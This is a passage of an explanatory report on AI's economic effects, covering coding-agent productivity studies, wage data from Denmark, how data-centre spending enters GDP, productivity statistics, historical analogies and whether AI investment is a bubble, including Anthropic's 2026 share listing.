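The last column is the sum of the other three. It combines people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers went through the whole increase. The 20% rise in releases is a more direct measurement of the effect of current tools alone.

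Lines of code exaggerate the contrast, since AI tends to write wordier code than people do. The drop from commits to releases is more informative, but the release estimate covers only developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption, about 12% of those who adopted agents. It also varies by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to roughly zero for OpenAI's Codex. A release can take months to prepare, so 30 weeks may be too short to see the full effect.

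Developers might also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, in which case the estimated effect would include work they would have done anyway. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro subscribers showed no lasting increase in commits, but people who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more. Even if Docker caused none of that increase, a bias of this size would account for only about a fifth of the 109% increase found for interactive agents.

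The two groups of researchers give different reasons why the gains grow over time. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, Demirer and colleagues saw the effect rise sharply when a better model, Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025, so they credit the models. In the other study, He and colleagues found that developers' output rose the more they had used AI, but could not separate this from the effect of new models. Companies that adopt AI late will get most of the benefit at once if better models are the main cause, but will have to wait for it if practice matters more.

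### Why faster coding does not mean equally fast releases

Suppose a release takes 100 days of work, with 30 spent writing code and 70 spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and coordinating with other teams. If AI makes the coding three times faster, coding takes 10 days and the whole release takes 80. Total time falls by only 20%, so the team can publish 25% more releases with the same labour.

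If coding takes a share s of the total time and becomes k times faster, the new time as a fraction of the old is

(1 − s) + s / k.

Even if coding took no time, the release would still take 70 days, so output could rise by at most 43% unless the team also sped up the other work.

The saving is smaller still if faster coding creates work later. If the team in the example needed another 10 days to review the additional code, the release would take 90 days and half the saving would be gone.

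Something similar happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Pull requests that the company attributed to AI took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. The company kept up mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. This removes much of the bottleneck if automated reviewers are good at finding faults; otherwise, the company has postponed some of the work that its extra output requires.

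Demirer and colleagues describe the narrowing with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor G, and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by a factor of

[θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the output of the one before, and σ measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. If σ were zero, extra code would be useless without extra people to deal with it. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 fit the autocomplete data best, so extra output does not easily replace human effort.

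With these values, autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code becomes an increase of about 54% in files and, after four more stages, about 9% in releases, close to the 10% that the economists measured. An unlimited supply of free code would also raise releases by only about 9%, because autocomplete already produces nearly all of the possible gain.

Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that limit. The most likely explanation is that agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. The limit can therefore move as AI takes over more of the work. Demirer and colleagues expect that the gap between code and releases may narrow. The exact numbers deserve little weight because the economists fitted a very simplified model to only a handful of measurements.

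### More apps, but not more use

Demirer and colleagues found that developers were publishing about 100,000 new iPhone apps a month by April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 before 2025. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and new Android apps recovered modestly after years of decline. These releases bring in no money if nobody wants them.

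Total use of new apps did not rise with their supply. The economists added up the downloads (or, for iPhone apps, the ratings) that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores. Demand can limit the gain even when the apps are good, since someone who spends an hour a day on phone games will not spend two hours just because there are twice as many games. New apps are also hard to find among so many others.

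Demirer and colleagues also rule out gains to users from finding apps that suit them better, because a growing share of new apps attracted almost no audience. On the iPhone, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

That does not follow, because the share can fall while the number rises. If new apps increase from 40,000 to 80,000 a month, and the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings rises from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users may also have switched to a better app without using more apps in total.

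App stores also leave out software that companies sell directly to other businesses or build for themselves, as some organisations in McKinsey's survey did instead of buying tools. The evidence on use is therefore good for consumer apps in their first months but limited for business software, where much of the value may lie.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Few other occupations record output in such detail, but tax records show what people earn and how long they work. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked these records to a late-2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including accounting, teaching, office clerical work and software development.

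Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out an average effect of chatbots of more than 2% on earnings or recorded hours by December 2024. They found no effect on earnings even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement did earn about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the gap did not widen afterwards.

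Total hours and the share of young workers changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces. Jobs for young people declined in several of the 11 occupations, but the companies that adopted chatbots did not cause the decline.

Output may have risen even though pay and hours stayed the same. If an accountant handles more clients in the same hours for the same salary, the employer or its customers get the benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check company accounts for this benefit because their data on company finances ended in 2022. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, but nobody measured what those tasks were worth.

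The gain may also have been too small to detect in pay. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated average time savings of 3%. If employers had passed half of that on to staff, earnings would have risen by 1.5%, which the study could not rule out.

Some of the saved time went into work that chatbots created, including human review outside software development. Checking AI's output and dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks workers described, and fitting AI into the workplace made up another 26%. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of chatbots, mostly dealing with students' use of AI.

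Chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may help people into better-paid work by giving them access to expertise they lack. That is plausible, but people often change jobs for higher pay, so the 12 points don't measure AI's effect on their earnings.

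Comparing users with non-users also misses any change that affects both groups equally. If chatbots lowered everyone's pay in an occupation by the same amount, the gap between users and non-users would not change. Humlum and Vestergaard consider this unlikely, partly because 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

A more serious limitation is that the study's data end in December 2024, when workers mostly used AI by asking a chatbot questions. The coding agents that Demirer and colleagues studied spread only in 2025, and no comparable register study has yet measured their effect on pay and hours.

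## Does AI show up in national growth and productivity figures?

According to Constantin, the panel's first reason for its finding is that AI's economic effect does not show up in macroeconomic data. To test this, economists have to separate what people gain by using AI from spending on data centres, which adds to the same national totals.

GDP is what households, companies and the government spend on finished goods and services, plus exports, minus imports. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) trace how AI enters this sum. Spending on data centres counts as investment. Sales of AI services count directly if the buyer is the final user, so a household's ChatGPT subscription is consumption and a foreign company's payment to an American cloud provider is an export. A subscription that an American law firm buys does not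 count directly, because the firm uses it to produce legal services. It raises GDP only if the firm then produces more.

Developers' spending on training models also counts as investment if they record it as research and development, so OpenAI can add to American GDP even while losing billions of dollars a year.

### Half of growth, or 0.3% of GDP?

According to a figure the panel cites, AI infrastructure made up half of American economic growth in 2025. Furman estimated in November 2026 that the data-centre boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

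Part of the difference arises because the panel's figure covers one year and Furman's covers more than two. If the economy grew by 2% in 2025, half of that growth would be one percentage point. Furman compares GDP in the third quarter of 2026 with what it would have been without the boom, which he dates from mid-2024. His 0.3% comes to less than 0.15 percentage points a year, so the panel's figure is still about seven times as large.

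Imports explain most of the rest. Suppose a country has a GDP of $1,000 billion, and its companies spend $20 billion more on data centres than the year before. They buy $15 billion of servers from abroad and pay $5 billion to local builders. Investment rises by $20 billion and imports by $15 billion, so the extra spending adds $5 billion to GDP, or 0.5%. If the rest of the economy adds $15 billion, GDP grows by 2%. Dividing the $20 billion of investment by the $20 billion of growth would credit data centres with all of the growth, but they account for only a quarter of it after imports are subtracted.

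American figures follow the same pattern. Furman assumes that companies import 75% of what they put into data centres, including about 90% of the computers but only about 10% of the construction. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. On that assumption, about one percentage point of the increase went on imports and 0.3 points on domestic production.

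Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment added more than one percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2025, or almost 0.3 points after imports are subtracted. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the average net contribution at around 20% of growth over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures give about 15%.

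Other published estimates are much larger. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's earlier calculation that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. It did not subtract imports. Furman also warned that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom, and that other sectors might then have made up about half of the lost growth. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) put AI's share at around one-third.

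| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure cited by the panel | 2025 | AI infrastructure | Half of growth |
| Furman's earlier figure, in Fortune | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software, including imports | 92% of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Technology investment minus technology imports | About 20% of growth |
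| Furman | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Data-centre spending above trend, with effects on the rest of the economy | GDP 0.3% higher |

Shares of growth are also unstable because total growth varies. A contribution of half a percentage point is half of the total when the economy grows by 1%, but an eighth when it grows by 4%. In the first half of 2025, GDP shrank in one quarter and grew in the next, so total growth was small and technology's share of it looked very large.

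Carpinelli and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment bank Evercore ISI that AI investment would have accounted for 70% of growth in the first half of 2025 if imports were not subtracted. The panel's figure of one half is therefore plausible as a share of growth before subtracting imports. It measures how much AI companies spent, but not how much of that money Americans earned by producing goods and services.

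Furman's estimate comes from a simulation with FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. The model accounts for interest rates, which rise when AI companies compete with everyone else for workers and materials in an economy near full employment. Higher rates discourage other investment, such as housing. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, though AI may not be the only cause.

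The boom in AI shares adds about as much to GDP as the construction does, because shareholders spend some of their gains. Furman finds that the two together have raised GDP by about 0.6%, but he calls this the result of "just one model, not the definitive truth".

Subtracting imports could also remove too much. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but Asian factories make them, and companies assemble many of the servers in Mexico and elsewhere. The price of an imported server therefore includes a large payment for American design, which should appear in the national accounts as an American export of services. If it does not, statisticians subtract the server's full price without counting the part that Americans earned. Carpinelli and colleagues give this as one reason why official figures may understate AI's contribution.

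Even a much larger number would not answer the panel's question, because Furman deliberately leaves any productivity gain from AI out of his simulation.

### The third quarter of 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1% over the quarter itself, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. AI construction and consumer spending both contributed to the upward revision.

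Fast GDP growth in a single quarter is poor evidence of an AI effect. GDP grew at a 4.3% rate in the third quarter of 2025, when technology investment net of imports contributed only 0.2 percentage points and consumer spending contributed 2.4.

Output per hour is closer to what the panel meant. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 2.1% higher in US nonfarm businesses than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is clearly faster than the average growth of 1% to 1.5% since the early 2000s (Marketplace, 2025). But productivity had already risen by 2.7% in 2024, before coding agents spread and when few firms used AI much. If AI were the main cause, growth should have sped up as AI use increased. The timing fits Carollo and colleagues' view that the recent pickup began before generative AI could have had much effect.

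Output per hour can rise without any new technology. If a town has a busy summer and the same waiters serve 110 customers an hour instead of 100, their output per hour rises by 10% and falls again in the autumn. Output per hour can also rise when companies buy more equipment for each worker or lay off the workers who produce least.

Economists try to remove some of these effects by calculating total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. They can also correct for how hard companies are working their existing staff and machines. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies one correction for hours and another for this rate of use, and the apparent technology boom disappears under either. Nobody observes the rate of use directly, so these corrections are estimates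 too. But they show that the headline figure alone cannot establish that technology has made work more productive, let alone that AI has.

### Attempts to isolate AI

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman Sachs economists found no meaningful link across the whole economy, but did find a productivity gain of about 30% in two specific uses. Both results can be right, because a 30% gain in work that produces 1% of national output would raise the total by only 0.3%.

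The most favourable official result comes from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares industries, because the accounts have no separate line for AI. It classes an industry as AI-intensive if it was in the quarter of sectors with the largest share of companies using AI in 2022. It then examines whether productivity in those industries pulled ahead of the others in 2022 and 2023, compared with 1998 to 2021.

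| Average growth per year | AI-intensive industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity, 1998–2021 | 0.75% | 0.47% |
| Total factor productivity, 2022–2023 | 2.01% | −0.41% |
| Labour productivity, 1998–2021 | 2.91% | 1.24% |
| Labour productivity, 2022–2023 | 2.99% | 0.02% |

The gap in total factor productivity growth widened by 2.1 percentage points a year, which is very unlikely to be due to chance under the model's assumptions. The gap in labour productivity growth widened by 1.3 points, but this result is less certain.

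Much of the size of these effects comes from a slowdown in the other industries. Labour productivity in the AI-intensive industries grew only 0.08 points faster than before, and almost all of the 1.3 points came from the collapse in growth elsewhere. For total factor productivity, the slowdown elsewhere accounts for about 40% of the estimated effect. The method counts this as a gain from AI on the assumption that the AI-intensive industries would have slowed just as much without it. That is a strong assumption for 2022 and 2023, when the economy was still adjusting after the pandemic and conditions varied widely between industries such as software and restaurants.

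The effect is also implausibly large given how little companies were using AI. Only 5.2% of companies used it in 2022, and a sector could count as AI-intensive if slightly more than 7% of its companies did. If those users produced 20% of an industry's output, they would have had to raise their own productivity growth by more than ten percentage points to raise the industry's by 2.1 points. They would have had to do this two years in a row, mostly with tools older than ChatGPT.

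When Highfill and Samuels instead classified industries by their AI use in 2018, the estimated effects fell by more than half, and neither was clearly different from zero. They could not separate companies that make AI from companies that use it, and they describe the results as preliminary. The study is therefore weak evidence against the panel's conclusion. Its data also end in 2023, so they don't show what happened after AI tools became much better.

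### Adding up gains on single tasks

Economists can also work upwards from studies of single tasks. If AI makes some of an economy's tasks cheaper, the total saving is roughly

share of tasks affected × cost saving on those tasks.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from estimates that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years. Together, these imply that companies would use AI for about 4.6% of all work. Early experiments suggested that AI cut the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the total cost of a task would fall by about 15%.

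Acemoglu expected AI to make some tasks 15% cheaper over ten years. Those tasks account for $46 of every $1,000 that the economy spends on production, so the saving is $6.90 and productivity rises by about 0.7%. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, far too little to detect in national statistics.

Newer evidence changes each of the inputs. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of GDP, about twice Acemoglu's starting share. Companies may also adopt it faster than Acemoglu assumed. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using AI tools by late 2024, and that the tools spread faster than personal computers or the internet did.

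The evidence on cost savings is less one-sided. Estimating savings from a workplace study requires converting extra output into saved labour. A programmer who produces 46% more pull requests needs 1 ÷ 1.46, or 68%, of the old time for each one, which saves 32% of the labour and about 18% of the total cost. But interactive coding agents raised software releases by only 20%, which implies savings of about 17% of the labour and 10% of the total cost. The 15% gain in customer support implies even smaller savings.

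| Inputs | Work AI could affect | Share of that work done with AI | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Wider reach | 40% | 23% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Wider reach and faster uptake | 40% | 50% | 15% | 3.0% |
| The same, with the saving on software releases | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2.0% |
| The same, with the saving on pull requests | 40% | 50% | 18% | 3.6% |

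The 50% is an assumption, and the last two rows apply results from programming to every other kind of work, which is probably too generous. Arnon's own forecast is close to the second row. He expects AI to raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and by nearly 3% by 2055. He expects the boost to annual growth to peak in the early 2030s and then fade almost completely, because productivity will stay higher but stop rising faster once companies are using AI wherever it helps.

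Furman's figure for data centres and their equipment is $840 billion, or about 2.5% of GDP, which implies an American economy of about $34 trillion. Acemoglu's gain of 0.7% would be worth about $235 billion a year. By the earlier estimate, the equipment that four companies are buying in 2026 would have to bring in about $425 billion a year from AI customers. Even with revenue from foreign customers and advertising, Acemoglu's gain would leave little to cover the spending planned after 2026. A gain of 3% would be worth about $1 trillion a year.

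The formula covers only work that people already do, so it leaves out new products and faster scientific discovery, which Carollo and colleagues think could raise productivity further. If faster research added 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth every year, the gain after ten years would be about 2%, nearly three times Acemoglu's total. But gains from faster research also have the least economic evidence, since a discovery has to become a product before it can raise output.

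### Computers, electric motors and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, and people who expect a large gain from AI often cite this as a reason for patience.

According to Highfill and Samuels, economists took about 13 years after the remark to agree that information technology had contributed a great deal to growth. They needed both more years of data and better statistics. In 1999, for example, the Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count software as an investment.

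The economists agreed that much of the improvement in total factor productivity came from the companies that made computers and chips, which were producing far better machines at lower prices. They found limited evidence that computers had raised productivity more widely among the companies that bought them, beyond the ordinary return on the equipment. That is less encouraging for users of AI. The United States now imports most of its AI servers, so foreign factories would get much of any similar gain from making hardware. But American companies develop many of the leading models, and rapid improvement in those could raise productivity as better chips did in the 1990s.

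Electricity is a better example of delayed gains among users. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that central power stations had opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw their big productivity gains only in the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that drove all the machines. Many owners at first just replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the same layout. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

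AI's productivity gains may plausibly be delayed because most companies, as McKinsey's survey found, have not fundamentally redesigned their work. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its procedures is like a factory that attaches a new motor to its old shaft. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) likewise attributes AI's minimal effect on aggregate productivity to low adoption, and expects that the effect could be quite large this decade if companies make the necessary complementary investments.

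Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse before it looks better. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a chart. Suppose a country has 1,000 workers who each produce $100,000 a year. In the second year, 50 of them stop serving customers to redesign their companies around AI, so measured output per worker falls to $95,000. In the third year they return to their old jobs and everyone produces 8% more than in the first year, which raises output per worker to $108,000.

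| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the statistics | $100 million | $95 million | $108 million |
| Value of the redesign work | – | $5 million | – |
| Full output | $100 million | $100 million | $108 million |
| Change in measured output per worker | – | −5% | +13.7% |
| Change in full output per worker | – | 0% | +8% |

The redesign is an investment, like a new building, but statisticians generally have no record of it and see only that the same number of workers sold less. They underestimate productivity growth in the second year and overestimate it in the third.

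The J-curve probably hides little of AI's effect so far. Companies would have to put a great deal of staff time into reorganising to lower measured productivity noticeably, but *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes AI adoption among American firms as "already widespread but shallow". Measured productivity has not dipped either, though other causes could have concealed a dip. David's explanation fits better, because most companies have not yet begun the reorganisation that would first lower measured productivity and later raise it. His explanation also implies that the gains will take longer to arrive.

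AI might spread through companies faster than electricity or computers did. Highfill and Samuels note that a company can use it without the large equipment purchases that computers required. But history can't reliably predict when productivity gains will appear, and the examples are selective because people remember the technologies that eventually produced them. A technology that never did much for productivity would also have had no visible effect on the statistics at first.

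### Benefits that GDP leaves out

The gains might also already exist but not be measured. The clearest candidate is consumer surplus, which Stanford HAI's AI Index estimates at $172 billion a year for American users of generative AI.

The estimate comes from a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who ran online choice experiments with 1,400 people in 2025 and 2,000 in early 2026. The experiments measured how much money people would accept to go without all generative AI tools for a month. The average for users in 2026 was $125. Multiplying by 12 months and 115 million users gives about $172 billion a year.

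The median was only $11.40, so half of the users would give up AI for a month for that sum or less. If everyone valued it at the median, the total would be less than $16 billion. More than nine-tenths of the estimate therefore depends on people who value AI far more than the typical user does. Some of them probably do value it that much, because they have built their working day around the tools, but such large answers are hard to check. Stanford HAI also reports that people who use AI for work place a higher value on it. Part of that value may already appear in GDP as higher output or pay.

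Taken at face value, $172 billion is about 0.5% of American GDP. It grew by $60 billion in a year, so counting it in GDP would have raised that year's growth by about 0.2 percentage points. That is large compared with most estimates of AI's effect on productivity, but too small to turn an ordinary year into a boom.

Stanford HAI says the surplus is far larger than what AI companies earn in the United States. It cites research by the economist William Nordhaus finding that innovators have historically kept only about 3% of the social gains from major technologies. If AI follows that pattern, it could be worth its cost to society even while its sellers lose money. The gap has become less extreme since early 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI now have combined annualized revenue of about $118 billion worldwide.

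Prices are another possible source of error. When a product improves, statisticians have to decide how much of its price is for the improvement. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Suppose the price of a program rises from $100 to $110 when it gains an AI assistant that is worth $20 to a household. If statisticians treat the extra $10 as inflation, they record no increase in output, even though the product is better.

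Errors in measuring AI affect GDP less when businesses are the buyers. If statisticians underestimate how much AI a bank received, they underestimate both the AI developer's output and the bank's inputs, and the two errors largely cancel out in GDP. But they also credit the bank with productivity that belongs to the developer, which can badly distort comparisons between industries, including the one Highfill and Samuels made.

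### What if the gains are simply small?

A simpler explanation is that AI does not yet save much in total. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives estimated a gain of 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. If they were right, macroeconomic data would look much as they do now, even without delayed or hidden benefits. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, adds that the quality of work can stagnate or worsen when people rely on AI for tasks it does badly. Such losses would cancel some of the gains researchers find on tasks that suit AI.

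More than one of these explanations can be true, since small gains today could be followed by large ones later. Light use probably explains most of the gains missing now, but it is unclear whether heavier use will bring proportionate gains. Different evidence would support each explanation.

| If the gains are | Researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Delayed | Companies that reorganised around AI pull ahead of similar companies after a few years, and whole industries follow |
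| Unmeasured | Direct counts, such as insurance claims settled or patients treated per hour, rise faster than official output in the same industry |
| Small | Heavy users stay level with similar companies for years, in direct counts as well as in sales |

National totals are too coarse to isolate AI's effect. Marketplace reports that Brynjolfsson, who is optimistic about AI, and the economist Robert Gordon have bet $400 on how much American productivity will grow this decade. If Brynjolfsson wins, that will show that productivity grew quickly, but not that AI was the reason.

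Data on individual companies would be better, especially if they linked AI use to output, prices and staff time spent on reorganisation. American surveys of AI use have not been good enough to provide this. The Census Bureau changed its definition of AI and its answer options from one survey to the next, and the share of companies that did not know whether they used AI rose from 6.7% in 2018 to 24.6% in 2022. Highfill and Samuels recommend consistent questions, finer industry detail and a clear separation between producing AI and using it. They would also need data for 2025 and 2026, when companies began to use agents for whole tasks, to test whether the better tools have had a larger effect.

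## Is the investment in AI a bubble?

Whether AI is a bubble depends on how its future profits compare with what investors have paid for them, not on its low returns so far. Suppose a group of data centres will earn nothing for four years and then $20 billion a year for ten. An investor who wants a 10% annual return could still pay about $84 billion for them. At a price of $250 billion, the investor would lose money however useful the data centres turned out to be, because they would earn only $200 billion in total.

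### The telecom crash

The internet changed the economy, but investing in it ruined many people. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Shareholders lost about $5 trillion, roughly $2 trillion of it in telecom companies.

Telecom companies had built their networks believing that demand was growing much faster than it was. Executives often repeated that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which would multiply it nearly 2,000 times in three years. It actually doubled about once a year, which multiplies it by eight over the same period. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through a single strand of fibre, so each cable could carry far more data, and the price of capacity collapsed. By common estimates, less than 5% of the fibre was in use in 2001, and at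 least 85% was still idle about four years after the crash began.

Video streaming and cloud computing later created demand for the fibre, but much of the profit went to people who had bought it cheaply. Global Crossing, which laid cables under the oceans, owed $12.4 billion when it went bankrupt in 2002. A Singaporean investor paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised company in 2003, and in 2011 a rival, Level 3, bought the whole company for about $3 billion, including debt. Cisco, which sold networking equipment to the builders, survived and prospered, but its shares did not return to their March 2000 price until December 2025.

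Most of the fibre laid in the telecom boom was idle from the start, whereas AI developers cannot get enough computing power. But chips cannot sit unused for ten years and still be useful, as fibre could. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If demand arrived five years late, the buildings and power connections would still be useful, but most of the equipment would be near the end of its life. A crash in AI would therefore leave less behind for later users than the telecom crash did.

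### Where the stock market's gains came from

The panel's market evidence concerns how much shareholders depend on AI. The panel attributes over 15% of the American stock market's gains in 2025 to Nvidia, a figure Constantin reports, and 60% to technology and communications companies combined.

The Nvidia figure matches two calculations for the S&P 500. The New York Times' *AI held up Wall Street in 2025, but will that continue?* gives 15%, from Howard Silverblatt of S&P Dow Jones Indices, and RBC Wealth Management's *U.S. equity returns in 2025* gives 15.5%. A company's contribution is roughly its share of the index multiplied by its own return. Nvidia made up about 7% of the index and rose nearly 40%, so it contributed about 2.8 percentage points of the index's 17.9% total return.

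The 60% most likely comes from Morningstar's *These stocks drove the US market's gains in 2025*, which attributes 40% of the gains in a broader American index to technology and 18% to communications. These sector figures don't measure AI's share of the gains. Some technology companies, including Salesforce (down 20%) and ServiceNow (down 28%), lost value because investors feared that AI would replace their products. Alphabet, however, supplied more than four-fifths of the gain in communications.

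Neither number shows that the shares are overpriced, and such concentration is not new. According to *A Handful of Stocks Are Driving Most of the Market’s Gains*, the ten stocks that contributed most to the S&P 500's return accounted for about 60% of it in 2025, compared with 63% in 2024 and 67% in 2023.

Evidence also suggests that profits drove the gains more than enthusiasm did. The investment firm First Trust calculates in *the sp 500 index 2025 recap* that higher earnings per share supplied 13.5 points of the 17.9% return, while investors' willingness to pay more for each dollar of earnings supplied 2.5 points.

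An investment boom raises reported profits by itself, which weakens that argument. Suppose a chipmaker sells a cloud company $60 billion of chips that cost $20 billion to make. The chipmaker reports a gross profit of $40 billion immediately, but the cloud company spreads its cost over six years, so its profit falls by only $10 billion in the first year. Together they report $30 billion more profit that year, even if nobody ever pays to use the chips. In that case, they would lose $20 billion between them over the six years. Some of the earnings growth of 2025 must come from this effect, and it would reverse if spending fell.

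### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026). Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI and Meta's data-centre lease in Louisiana fit that description. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. Their AI-related bond sales should pass $305 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount.

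The Committee does not say that AI is a bubble. Its main worry is that these ties make it easier for trouble in one market to spread to another. It also thinks that share prices still look high on some measures, even after falling in November, and that they depend heavily on AI delivering the profits investors expect. A year earlier, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), it judged American share valuations to be close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. In September 2026 the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also warned that concentrated and intertwined investments could lead to a correction, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*.

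A central bank has to prepare even for unlikely bad outcomes, so its warnings are better evidence of how much damage a fall could do than of how likely a fall is.

### Anthropic's share price

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI developer to sell shares to the public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It priced its shares at $83. The flotation raised a record $93.5 billion, including proceeds from extra shares that the underwriting banks later bought, according to Reuters' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026).

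Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day of trading at $97.17 (AP, *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record*, 2026). On 24 November, while technology shares were falling, they touched $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). Ten days later they were 45% above the offer price, at about $120 (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). No quarter had ended in between, so investors had no new quarterly results.

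The value of a company whose profits lie mostly in the future is very sensitive to small changes in expectations, so such swings need not be a sign of mania. The table assumes that investors want a return of 10% a year, and that in five years Anthropic keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and its shares trade at 25 times that profit. It also assumes that revenue starts from the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year and that the company issues no more shares.

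| Share price | Value of the company | Revenue needed in five years | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75.61 (low of 24 November) | $1.4 trillion | $350 billion | 39% |
| $97.17 (close of 19 November) | $1.8 trillion | $450 billion | 46% |
| About $120 (4 December) | $2.2 trillion | $560 billion | 53% |

The price rose by nearly 60% from its low, but an investor could justify that by expecting growth of 53% a year instead of 39%. Nobody can forecast five years of growth that precisely for a company whose revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was seven times that of the whole of 2025. (The company values follow from Reuters' figures, which imply about 18 billion shares. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, probably uses a narrower count of shares.)

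Anthropic's share price can show what the people now trading the shares expect of the company, but it is a poor guide to what investors in general think. The flotation covered only about 6% of the company, and many insiders have to wait before they can sell the rest of their holdings. Anthropic is also about to join the Nasdaq-100, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Is Riding High On Wall Street After its IPO* (2026), and funds that copy that index will have to buy the shares at any price, whatever their managers think of the company.

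Anthropic's share price also cannot show whether AI as a whole pays its way, because the company could justify its value by taking customers from OpenAI, without customers spending any more on AI in total. An early fall below the offer price means little. Reuters notes that Facebook's shares fell below their offer price on their second day of trading in 2012.

### Borrowed money and few customers

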